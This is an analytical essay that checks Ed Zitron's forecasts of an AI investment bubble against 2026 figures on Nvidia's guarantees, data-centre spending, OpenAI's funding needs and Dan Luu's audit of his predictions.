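Zitron also doubted that neoclouds could build the capacity they had sold, since Oracle and its partner Crusoe were taking about two and a half years to build a single gigawatt. However, neoclouds build at many sites at once. Nvidia expected its neocloud partners to finish 2026 with 8 gigawatts installed, up from about 3 a year earlier.

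### Nvidia as guarantor

By August 2026 Nvidia had gone much further than the arrangements Zitron described. It was investing in AI companies and promising to pay some of their bills.

| Nvidia's support, August 2026 | Amount | When Nvidia loses money |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in leading AI labs | Nearly $50 billion invested | The shares fall in value |
| Guarantee of OpenAI's leases in Ohio | Up to $105 billion | OpenAI stops paying |
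| Guarantees of neoclouds' data-centre leases | Up to $3.5 billion | A neocloud stops paying |
| Contracts to rent cloud computing | $29 billion | Nvidia has no use for the computing |

The Ohio guarantee is by far the largest item. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says Nvidia "agreed to spend as much as $105 billion" on the site. The $105 billion is the most Nvidia would owe if OpenAI failed to pay, so the wording could cause the same misunderstanding Zitron had complained about a year earlier. The guarantee covers land, power and buildings for 4.25 gigawatts, which OpenAI will lease for 20 years and fill almost entirely with Nvidia systems. It takes effect in stages as the data centres become ready, beginning in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year, which starts in early 2028. Nvidia's exposure shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. Nvidia expects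 each generation of equipment at the site to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion.

Nvidia also offers neoclouds a minimum income. It commits to pay for part of a data centre's capacity whether or not anyone uses it, and in return takes a share of the rent above that minimum. Kress explained that the guarantee gives lenders the confidence to fund the project, but then insisted that "independent capital still underwrites every deal on its own merits".

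She acknowledged that some people would call this circular financing, but answered that the labs' customers are real and that Nvidia can move its systems to somebody else if a lab fails. She expected the labs that needed Nvidia's financial backing to account for about a quarter of its business in the following year.

Kress's argument holds if OpenAI loses customers to Anthropic or Google, since the winner would want the chips. It fails if demand falls across the industry, because nobody would need the spare systems and Nvidia's sales would be shrinking as the guarantees came due. At the pace of the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, Nvidia would need about nine months of free cash flow (cash from operations after spending on long-lived assets) to cover $105 billion. It would need far longer after a crash in chip sales.

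Zitron's worry about circular deals was therefore better founded in August 2026 than in September 2025, when he wrote the essay. At that time, outsiders would have borne most of the loss if a customer failed. The guarantees move some of that loss to Nvidia and its shareholders. But Nvidia will owe nothing on the Ohio leases until 2028 at the earliest, so the guarantees make a later collapse more damaging without making it happen sooner.

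### Spending and borrowing in 2026

Zitron put data-centre spending in 2025 at $400 billion to $500 billion. The lower figure was a conservative estimate, and he reached the higher one by allowing for private credit, which was supplying $50 billion a quarter. But those loans may have paid for spending already included in the $400 billion. A company that borrows $10 billion and spends it on a data centre adds $10 billion to the industry's spending, not $20 billion. His adjustment makes sense only for builders whose spending the $400 billion left out.

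Spending continued to rise. Nvidia said in August 2026 that the five largest hyperscalers alone were expected to spend nearly $800 billion that year and $1.3 trillion in 2027. Nvidia benefits when people believe such forecasts, though its sales were growing quickly enough to make the 2026 figure plausible. It also said that venture capital investment in AI had passed $400 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $265 billion in all of 2025, and that companies spent roughly 70% of this money on computing.

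Zitron expected private lenders to notice how little revenue backed the neoclouds' contracts. Lenders do seem to have been cautious about some borrowers. Kress said that the leading labs were growing faster than "their balance sheets and credit profiles can support", and that lenders typically wanted a long-term customer to guarantee payment before they would finance a data centre. Nvidia offered its own guarantees because the labs and neoclouds could not borrow enough without them.

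Strong borrowers had no such trouble. In a single quarter, Nvidia raised $24.9 billion of debt and spent $19.7 billion buying back its own shares. In August it announced plans with six financial firms, including Apollo, Blackstone and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. Those plans still depended on definitive agreements, as the $100 billion for OpenAI once had.

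### The $72 billion test

The essay also makes one forecast that readers can check against Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia's revenue had grown 56% in the year to its most recent quarter, its slowest growth in more than two years, and Zitron called it "insane" to expect such rates to continue. He calculated that growth of 55% would require revenue of $72.385 billion in the second quarter of fiscal 2027, close to Microsoft's quarterly revenue at the time.

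Nvidia (2026) reported $96.221 billion for that quarter, up 106% and a third more than the figure Zitron thought improbable. The next quarter, it reported $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier.

Nvidia's investments in its customers cannot explain most of this. In the first half of fiscal 2027, it spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies. Subtracting all of that from its revenue for the half-year leaves $135.4 billion, up 51% from the $89.6 billion left by the same subtraction a year earlier. This treats every dollar invested as if it came back as a chip order, which overstates how much came back, since some of the money went to firms that finance infrastructure, and OpenAI and Anthropic were also developing their own chips. The calculation omits loans that customers obtained with Nvidia's help, but it rules out the simplest version of the claim, that Nvidia is mostly paying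 itself.

Yet Nvidia's revenue also isn't evidence that the people who use AI will pay enough for it. Nvidia records a sale when it sells systems to a cloud company or a reseller, long before the chips have earned back what they cost. The buyer may be paying with profits from an older business, loans or investors' money. If a cloud company overestimates demand, Nvidia's accounts look the same as if the forecast were correct, until the orders stop.

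Some customers had not yet paid Nvidia either. The amount owed rose by $22.3 billion in the second quarter, while quarterly revenue rose by $14.6 billion from the previous quarter. Kress attributed the slower payment to longer terms for large purchases by customers with good credit, so it was not a sign of distress. But the slower payment helps explain why Nvidia's cash from operations fell by half, to $24.1 billion, in a quarter of record sales.

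Payments from AI companies' customers are better evidence of demand than cloud contracts are, and Anthropic's revenue had grown enormously. Cloud companies had more than $2 trillion of future business under contract by August, according to Kress. But an AI lab that signs such a contract is promising to pay with money it mostly hasn't earned yet. Anthropic's own commitments equalled about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace.

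## OpenAI's funding gap and the predicted collapse

Zitron's fourth premise is that OpenAI has promised more money than anyone can supply. In September 2025 he put its needs at more than a trillion dollars over four years. OpenAI can pay part of that from revenue and money it has already raised, so the funding gap is smaller than the total. The total may also include some data centres twice.

### The trillion-dollar sum

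A few days before the essay, in *OpenAI Needs A Trillion Dollars In The Next Four Years*, Zitron calculated the cost of a gigawatt from the site that Oracle and Crusoe were building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. Construction there cost $15 billion for 1.2 gigawatts, or $12.5 billion per gigawatt. Eight buildings with 50,000 GPUs each come to about 333,000 per gigawatt, which cost $20 billion at $60,000 apiece. On these figures, the ten gigawatts in Nvidia's letter of intent would cost $125 billion for construction and $200 billion for chips, or $325 billion in total.

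Zitron's estimate of the cost per gigawatt was probably too low. OpenAI executives had told Bloomberg that a gigawatt cost about $50 billion. Nvidia later put its sales at about $40 billion per gigawatt, and adding Zitron's figure for construction brings the total to about $52.5 billion.

| Main items in Zitron's sum | Billions of dollars | Status in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems | 325 | Letter of intent |
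| Computing from Oracle | 300 | Contract |
| Backup capacity | 100 | Plan |
| Microsoft's cloud, to the end of 2028 | 41 | Planned spending |
| Computing from CoreWeave | 22.4 | Contract |

These items come to about $788 billion. Zitron gets to more than $1 trillion by adding custom chips, data centres abroad, computing from Google and OpenAI's running costs. Only the two contracts, worth $322 billion, clearly bound OpenAI to pay.

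The $300 billion for Oracle is rent, which Oracle needs to recover what it spends on buildings and chips. Adding a data centre's cost to the rent on it therefore counts that cost twice.

Zitron may have counted some spending twice, depending on whether Nvidia's ten gigawatts included the seven that OpenAI had planned with Oracle and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, under the name Stargate. He asks a similar question in his Where's Your Ed At essay and complains that nobody seems to know the answer, but his total of 17 gigawatts assumes no overlap. If the ten included all seven, and OpenAI's rent covered them, he counted about $228 billion of the $325 billion twice, and the total for the items in the table would fall to about $561 billion.

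Zitron knew that partners would put up much of the capital. His earlier article divides the total into $500 billion for OpenAI's own operations and $432 billion that partners would have to raise, and he argues that somebody has to find the money either way. That is a fair claim about the whole industry's need for capital, but an industry-wide total should leave out the rent that repays the builders.

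### The supply of capital

Zitron then estimated how much money investors had. He added up the cash available at what he calls the top ten private equity firms (he lists eleven) and got $477 billion. Direct lending by JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs brought this to $562 billion. American venture funds would have another $164 billion at the end of 2025.

Zitron believed that $325 billion "exceeds the available private capital in the world", but by his own figures these sources together had $726 billion, more than twice as much. Most of that money had other uses, so OpenAI could not have counted on getting it.

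The estimate also leaves out most of the money that paid for data centres in 2026, including the profits of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, public share sales, corporate bonds and state investment funds. It treats capital as a fixed amount, although funds raise new money every year. Zitron concedes that funds can raise more, but points out that investors had got hardly any money back from AI.

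Zitron writes in *The OpenAI Bubble* that by July 2026 hyperscalers could no longer pay for their data centres from cash flow alone. Together with Nvidia and SpaceX, they had raised $244 billion that year. The boom therefore depended more on lenders than it had in 2025, so a loss of confidence could stop it more easily.

Jon Sakoda, an investor at Decibel Partners, gave the warning that venture capital would run out in six quarters if funds kept investing at the pace of mid-2025. He thought the money would last until the end of 2028 without OpenAI and Anthropic. Zitron counted the six quarters to about February 2027, so the deadline has not quite passed. But the money has not run out, even though the pace of investment rose enormously. Nvidia counted more than $400 billion of venture investment in AI in the first half of 2026 alone, well over twice what American funds were supposed to have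 left. Much of it came from outside those funds. For example, Nvidia and SoftBank agreed to supply about half of OpenAI's $122 billion round that spring.

Gil Luria told Zitron "No of course there isn't enough capital for all of this", but he expected the money to last a while longer. He has been right so far. Nobody has financed all 17 gigawatts, and investors were still paying for more data centres fourteen months later.

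The bank HSBC estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI would be $207 billion short by 2030. The estimate is far below a trillion because HSBC subtracted the revenue and funding it expected OpenAI to have. The gap is hard but possible to fill, and OpenAI raised more than half that amount in a single round four months later.

### What OpenAI raised and spent

OpenAI cleared the first obstacle Zitron named. He warned that the company would lose $20 billion from SoftBank if it did not convert to a for-profit by the end of 2025. OpenAI completed the conversion in October, and SoftBank paid the remaining $22.5 billion. To raise the money, SoftBank sold its entire stake in Nvidia and borrowed against its shares in the chip designer Arm.

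Zitron also mocked OpenAI's forecasts, calling it "ethically questionable" for the finance chief, Sarah Friar, to sign off on them. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) gives the figures that OpenAI expected by December 2026.

| Billions of dollars | Forecast in 2025 | Expected in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2026 | 29–30 | 35 |
| Cash burn, 2026 | 17 | 45 |
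| Revenue, 2027 | 60 | 105 |
| Cash burn, 2027 | 35 | 40 |

The OpenAI revenue forecast that Zitron found absurd was too low. He had better reason to distrust the company's cash forecast, because OpenAI later expected to burn more than two and a half times as much cash in 2026 as it had originally projected.

He was also nearly right about the longer term. In 2025 OpenAI expected to burn $116 billion before its cash flow turned positive in 2030. Zitron argued that this was too little to cover the Oracle contract and expected OpenAI to burn more than $290 billion by 2029. In July 2026 OpenAI told investors it expected to burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. That month, however, Zitron wrote that OpenAI intended to burn over $852 billion by 2030, which is about what it planned to spend on computing. The projected burn is far smaller because OpenAI also expected $840 billion of revenue over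 those years, according to IT之家's *AI太烧钱* (2026), a Chinese report on the presentation.

Subtracting the $122 billion round from the projected burn leaves $156 billion still to raise, less any cash OpenAI already had. The presentation showed the $122 billion running out in 2028. OpenAI was receiving the money in stages, and Zitron counted at least $50 billion paid by July.

The projection also depends on very fast growth. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and that its quarterly results were running almost 20% below its internal projections. From that level, monthly sales would have to grow by about 11% every month in 2027 to produce $105 billion for the year. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth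 Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted employees to focus on short-term revenue instead of gaining users.

Raising money had also become harder. In June OpenAI was preparing to list its shares at a valuation of $1 trillion, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. It later postponed the listing and tried to raise money privately. By December it had cut that round to $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and given investors more time, but still hadn't closed it. OpenAI had no credit rating from the major agencies, which made borrowing expensive.

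Anthropic, meanwhile, raised more than $100 billion by going public in November, and the market valued it at $1.4 trillion in early December. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that their valuations should be more than 20% apart. Investors had capital but preferred to give it to OpenAI's rival, so OpenAI could still run out of money. For the whole industry to collapse, investors would also have to lose interest in Anthropic, or abandon it because OpenAI's failure scared them away.

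One way trouble at OpenAI could spread is through SoftBank, which paid for its share of the 2026 round with a $40 billion loan due in March 2027. SoftBank also tried to borrow $10 billion against its OpenAI shares, then reduced the request to $6 billion. When banks still hesitated, it offered to guarantee repayment from its other assets.

### Contracts and plans in 2026

Totals for OpenAI's commitments vary because people count different things. Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years in November 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. By July this had risen to $750 billion, according to Rochefort (2026), *OpenAI flambe*. Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports a figure of $856 billion from that month's investor presentation.

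OpenAI's signed contracts matter more for a funding gap than its spending plans, which it can revise without breaking a contract. Those contracts had grown since the essay. Zitron calculated in July that OpenAI accounted for $748 billion of the future business that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had under contract, and at least $70 billion more at smaller suppliers. By his figures, OpenAI's binding commitments therefore came to more than $800 billion. Less than a year earlier, in 2025, he had reached a trillion dollars only by stretching $322 billion of clear obligations.

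The Oracle contract survived, although Zitron had doubted that Oracle could afford to build the data centres. In November 2026 Oracle announced that it had "secured all the funding we need". It had just raised another $20 billion, according to *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026). Oracle said Abilene was nearly complete and that it expected to hand over Nvidia's newest systems at its next large site within weeks.

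That settles whether Oracle can build, but OpenAI may still be unable to pay. The rating agency S&P estimated that OpenAI accounted for about half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracted business, and warned that Oracle could be left with enormous leases if OpenAI defaulted. S&P lowered Oracle's rating to BBB. Zitron called this the last level before junk, but BBB− is between them.

Anthropic had made commitments on a similar scale, with $895.4 billion listed in its prospectus. Totals compiled from its public announcements are much lower. In July Zitron listed $200 billion for Google's computing and hardware, a $19 billion lease over 20 years, a SpaceX deal at $15 billion a year, and $35 billion of debt for buying Google's chips. The total depends on how many years of the SpaceX deal one includes, and counting both the debt and the chips it pays for would again be double counting. Companies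 also sign some contracts without announcing them. Anthropic's total is not directly comparable with OpenAI's $856 billion, which is a plan for spending up to 2030.

The best remaining argument for a funding gap is that falling prices could reduce revenue. A reader whom Tsai quotes expects programmers to move much of their work to cheaper models that anyone can download and run, leaving both companies with too little revenue to meet their commitments. OpenAI's presentation allowed for price cuts in response to such models and to Anthropic. Revenue can shrink even as use of AI grows, if prices fall faster.

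### When the collapse was due

In *AI Bubble 2027*, Zitron defines the bubble's collapse as big technology companies pulling away, investment drying up, and AI companies dying because they "can't raise more money, can't go public, and can't sell to ...". He expected this to unfold through a series of events that could take a year or more.

That article, from August 2025, is the best guide to what he meant by "the near future" a month later. In it, Zitron declined to give a strict timeline but described what he believed could happen in the next 18 months. He also named conditions he thought would end the boom, most of which had not occurred by December 2026. He expected Nvidia's growth to slow, but it rose from 56% to over 100%. He expected CoreWeave to fail, but in October 2026 *AI Had Better Work Out* (Zitron, 2026) listed it among the companies in the Nasdaq 100, a stock index. He thought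 going public would be almost impossible for OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI's unfinished funding round comes closest to meeting one of his conditions.

| Forecast | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The bubble pops "No later than Q2 2026" | June 2026 | Failed |
| Collapse within about 18 months (August 2025) | February 2027 | Open, but very unlikely |
| OpenAI fails in 2027 (July 2026) | December 2027 | Open |
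| OpenAI does not survive until 2029 (September 2025) | 2029 | Open |
| The bubble is on its way to bursting (November 2026) | None | Cannot fail |

The forecast of collapse "in the near future" also has no deadline, but it should still be judged. If Zitron meant the 18 months he had just written about, the collapse would have to happen by about March 2027. It could take a year or more, so there is little time left for it to begin and finish.

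In a passing remark, Zitron imagines "the Hellmouth" swallowing OpenAI in 2027. This is still a more useful prediction than the essay's, because it names a company and a year. OpenAI's cash makes failure that year unlikely unless investors withhold money they have already promised or revenue falls well short.

Luu quotes Zitron explaining that he gives fewer dates because "it isn't super useful to attach things to time". Zitron stood by his prediction but preferred to describe the conditions under which the bubble would pop. Conditions can be a good substitute for dates if events could prove them wrong, but listing what must happen before the bubble bursts isn't a prediction that any of it will happen.

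### Dan Luu's audit

Luu compiled the longest check of Zitron's forecasts after seeing a Reddit post that mocked them. Because the post might have included only the worst examples, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions without favouring right or wrong ones, then read or skimmed the articles it linked to. Luu dropped cases where ChatGPT had misread Zitron, as well as forecasts that could not fail or had not yet come due.

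Luu found that almost all of Zitron's remaining forecasts were wrong, as were his reasons for them. In late 2024, for example, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", relying on an outside estimate that Facebook was losing users, but Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025. Zitron also wrote that somebody at Google should lose their job for forecasting that its Gemini assistant would have 500 million users by the end of 2025, but it reached 750 million.

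Luu objects to the confidence of these claims as much as to the errors. A forecaster who is 99% sure should be wrong about once in a hundred forecasts. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A wrong forecast at 99% scores 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1, while a correct one scores 0.0001. Zitron rarely gives percentages, so Luu infers his confidence from his language.

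This scoring also explains why Luu left out Zitron's claim that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. The Reddit post had listed it as a failed prediction of collapse. Luu calls this a misreading, since OpenAI did raise the money. But the claim was certain to come true, because a company that spends more than it earns must either raise more money or collapse. Averaging ninety-nine such certainties with one disastrous forecast would lower the score from 0.98 to about 0.01 without showing any insight.

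Luu admits that the audit almost certainly contains errors. Luu wrote it on four hours of sleep, and a reader had already corrected a forecast matched to the wrong OpenAI model. Nobody rated the predictions independently, and because ChatGPT chose them, they cannot give a reliable accuracy rate for everything Zitron has written. But the failed predictions are easy to verify, and they are enough to show that Zitron's certainty is a poor guide to whether he is right. They are weaker evidence about whether OpenAI can pay its bills, which Luu finds uninteresting compared with what the models can do.

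In *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, Heer puts some of the blame on the press, complaining that Vanity Fair asked Zitron only one question about his failed predictions and accepted his answer that he had learned a lot since 2024. Heer still wants criticism of AI, but from more careful people.

Some of Zitron's defenders reply that he is early, not wrong. That is a reasonable defence of the collapse forecast, since bubbles often last longer than their critics expect, but it doesn't work for a forecast whose deadline has passed or a claim that models had already stopped improving. Zitron (2026), in *Bursting Bubbles*, adds that the people who demand dates from him don't predict who will profit or when. That is true of some of them, but OpenAI's forecasts gave years and amounts, and its 2026 revenue exceeded the forecast he ridiculed.

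Whether OpenAI's failure proved Zitron right would also depend on its cause. If the company ran out of money in 2027 because it had promised too much to Oracle and Microsoft, he would have identified the danger two years in advance. If its customers had left for Anthropic, he would have correctly predicted the company's failure but been wrong about demand for generative AI.
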